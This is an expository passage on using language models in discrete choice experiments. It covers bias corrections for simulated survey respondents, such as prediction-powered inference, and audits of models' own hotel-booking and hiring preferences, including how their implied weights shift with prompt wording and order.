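Simply adding simulated answers to human ones pulls the estimates toward the model's weights. If people give brevity a weight of 0.4 and the model's choices imply 0.1, then 100 human and 900 simulated choices give roughly 0.13. Wang, Zhang and Zhang saw this in *Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024) when they added model answers to 50 human choices about COVID-19 vaccines. The error didn't shrink as they added more model answers, and with most models it grew.

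Prediction-powered inference has people and the model answer some of the same tasks, then uses the difference between their answers to correct the model's results. Suppose the model picks the short answer in 48% of 10,000 pairs. People judge a random sample of 500 of these pairs and pick the short answer in 57% of them, while the model picks it in 47% of the same 500. The corrected estimate is 48 + (57 − 47) = 58%. The correction removes the bias however poorly the model predicts people's choices.

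A poor model still adds noise. When people and the model both choose each option about half the time, this simple correction is more precise than the human sample alone only if the model agrees with people on more than 75% of pairs. Newer versions give the model's answers less weight when they predict human choices badly. With the best weight and plenty of simulated answers, 80% agreement reduces the number of human labels needed by about 36%, and 90% agreement reduces it by 64%.

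Wang, Zhang and Zhang correct each simulated choice instead of the average. They use the small human sample to estimate how likely people are to choose each option, given the attributes and the language model's choice. If people choose the short answer in 70% of similar pairs where the language model does, each simulated choice of the short answer counts as 0.7 of a choice for it and 0.3 of a choice for the other answer. They fit the logit model to these probabilities. In the vaccine survey, this reduced the human data needed by between 24.9% and 79.8%.

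Lu and colleagues treat anything the model produces, including its written reasoning, as a possible clue to what people would choose. On vaccine choices, they halved the estimation error and needed over 75% fewer human labels, although the model predicted only 54% of choices correctly. They also prove that in large samples their estimates are at least as precise as those from human data alone, provided that the tasks people answer are selected at random. A developer who sends people only the hardest pairs would have to correct for that selection.

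The large saving is surprising because the language model received only the attributes already in the logit model. If the logit model describes people's choices correctly, the language model's output adds no information about the weights in a large sample. The gain must therefore come from steadier estimates in small samples, or from choices that the logit model describes badly. A developer should check whether a statistical method that keeps small-sample estimates from becoming extreme does as well without a language model.

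### Running 10% of the human sample

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, propose surveying about 10% of the usual number of people and simulating the rest. They tested this on an existing survey in which customers chose between stores with different delivery options. For one product, they kept the choices of 10% of the customers, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer for the others, and compared the resulting weights with those from the full survey.

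| Data used | Change in average percentage error, compared with the 10% human sample alone |
|---|---|
| Simulated choices alone | +0.11 |
| Human and simulated choices, simply combined | −8.42 |
| Corrected simulated choices | −16.63 |

Simply combining the data helped here, unlike in the vaccine survey. When the human sample is very noisy, even biased data can reduce the total error. The correction helped more, but Zhang, Li and colleagues didn't test a version that used only the attributes, so it is unclear how much the language model contributed. The changes also don't show how much error remained, and one product is weak evidence for a general rule.

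Their second test used a real experiment that changed the delivery options in some US regions. In the full experiment, the share of same-day deliveries fell by 0.60 ± 0.08 percentage points. Using human data from 10% of regions and simulated customers elsewhere, one correction method estimated a fall of 0.65 ± 0.10 in the remaining regions, close to the full result, but another estimated 0.39 ± 0.09 from the same data. A company that had run only the small experiment would therefore have had two precise but incompatible answers. The human data from the 10% of regions alone gave a much less precise estimate of 0.57 ± 0.27.

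### Matching averages without matching people

A language model can match the average human choice without reproducing the differences between people. In the small-talk example, people choose the answer with small talk 38% of the time, although 60% of them slightly favor it. If a model gave every simulated person a 38% chance of choosing that answer, it would match the average, but no simulated person would favor small talk, and a mixed logit fitted to those choices would show no disagreement.

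Giving the model a thousand personas doesn't solve this if the personas barely change its choices. In the delivery survey, Claude matched customers' choices 42.8% of the time with no personal information, 42.4% with a basic customer profile, and 52.4% with seven of the customer's own earlier choices. A developer who wants to personalize an assistant therefore still has to collect choices from each person.

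Simulated answers are safer for planning a survey. They can reveal confusing wording or provide first guesses at the weights for a D-efficient design. Bad guesses would make the design less efficient, but people's own choices would still determine the final estimates.

### Choice experiments on the models themselves

Researchers can also use these methods to measure the weights implied by a model's own choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to book hotel rooms for a user. Each model chose one room from each of 240 pairs, and the researchers divided the weight on each feature by the weight on price. The table compares the results, in Hong Kong dollars per night, with those of a 2015 study of people's preferences for rooms in a Hong Kong hotel.

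| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Better minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone in the room | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

People would pay more for the view than for the club, but the choices of all three models imply the opposite. Old prices can't explain this reversal, because inflation would affect both amounts. The prompt's detailed description of the club's breakfast and cocktails explains part of it. With a shorter description, Llama's value for the club fell to 864, still more than its value for the view. Adding a sentence or two about the harbor roughly doubled Gemini's value for the view and more than quadrupled the others'. A hotel could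 exploit this by writing longer descriptions.

The estimates are unstable in other ways. Swapping the order of the two rooms raised GPT-4o's value for the view from 116 to 365 and lowered Llama's from 511 to 193. When the prompt described a business traveler whose company paid for everything, Gemini's implied value for club access was HK$92,562 a night, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. This estimate was so large because price hardly affected Gemini's choices in this case, and the calculation divides by the weight on price, which was near zero.

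Models can answer far more questions than people, so researchers can test every combination of attributes. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, created 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers and 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each of the 172,800 pairings three times on a 10-point scale. Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, having no record on the platform lowered it by 1.2, and unsuitable skills lowered it by 0.7. Asking for less than the offered daily rate also lowered the score.

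Names that suggested a woman or an Arab man had almost no effect on average. However, for candidates with Arabic names, the model penalized a missing track record 0.07 points more and a lack of experience 0.07 points less. These differences are small next to the main penalties, but the average effect alone would not have shown them. Demographic traits mattered more when the model ranked candidates side by side, which is closer to a choice experiment.

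### Giving people and a model the same design

To find out where a model's weights differ from people's, a researcher can show both the same pairs with the same wording, vary the order, and fit a logit model to each set of choices. Suppose this produces the following weights for answers from an assistant:

| Attribute | People's weight | Model's weight | People's tradeoff rate, in points of accuracy | Model's tradeoff rate, in points of accuracy |
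|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (10 points) | 1.2 | 2.4 | | |
| Depth | 0.6 | 1.2 | 5 | 5 |
| Brevity | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Caution | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 5 |

The model's weights on depth and accuracy are both twice as large as people's, so the tradeoff between the two is the same. Its tradeoffs differ from people's because it gives too little weight to brevity and too much to caution. A developer who uses this model to judge answers would know to correct those two weights.

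The audit *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compares models using AMCEs instead of raw weights and describes the AMCE as free of scale. But AMCEs, like raw weights, shrink when choices are less consistent, so tradeoff rates are safer for comparing a model with people.

Hoffmann and colleagues explain how to run their design with human recruiters but have not done so. Recruiters would know that the profiles were invented, but their answers would determine which real candidates the platform recommended to them, giving them a reason to answer carefully. Each recruiter could rate only a small fraction of the combinations, so the human estimates would be much less precise than the model's, which would limit the comparison to the larger effects.

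### Models trained on human labels

When the attribute weights estimated from a model's choices match those estimated from human preference labels, the reason may be only that the model learned from similar labels. Suppose labelers often miss factual errors and choose longer answers because they seem more accurate. A model trained on those labels will tend to favor longer answers too. If a developer then uses the model to simulate respondents, its choices will seem to confirm that people like length, although the labels and the simulated choices both reflect the labelers' mistake.

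A model trained on human labels may also fail to reproduce people's preferences on new comparisons, as happened with the reward models that favored longer rewrites. To check the labels, a developer needs new human choices on pairs in which length and accuracy vary independently, with some participants seeing a fact-checker's findings. The developer can then test the model on the same pairs to see whether it learned people's values or their errors.
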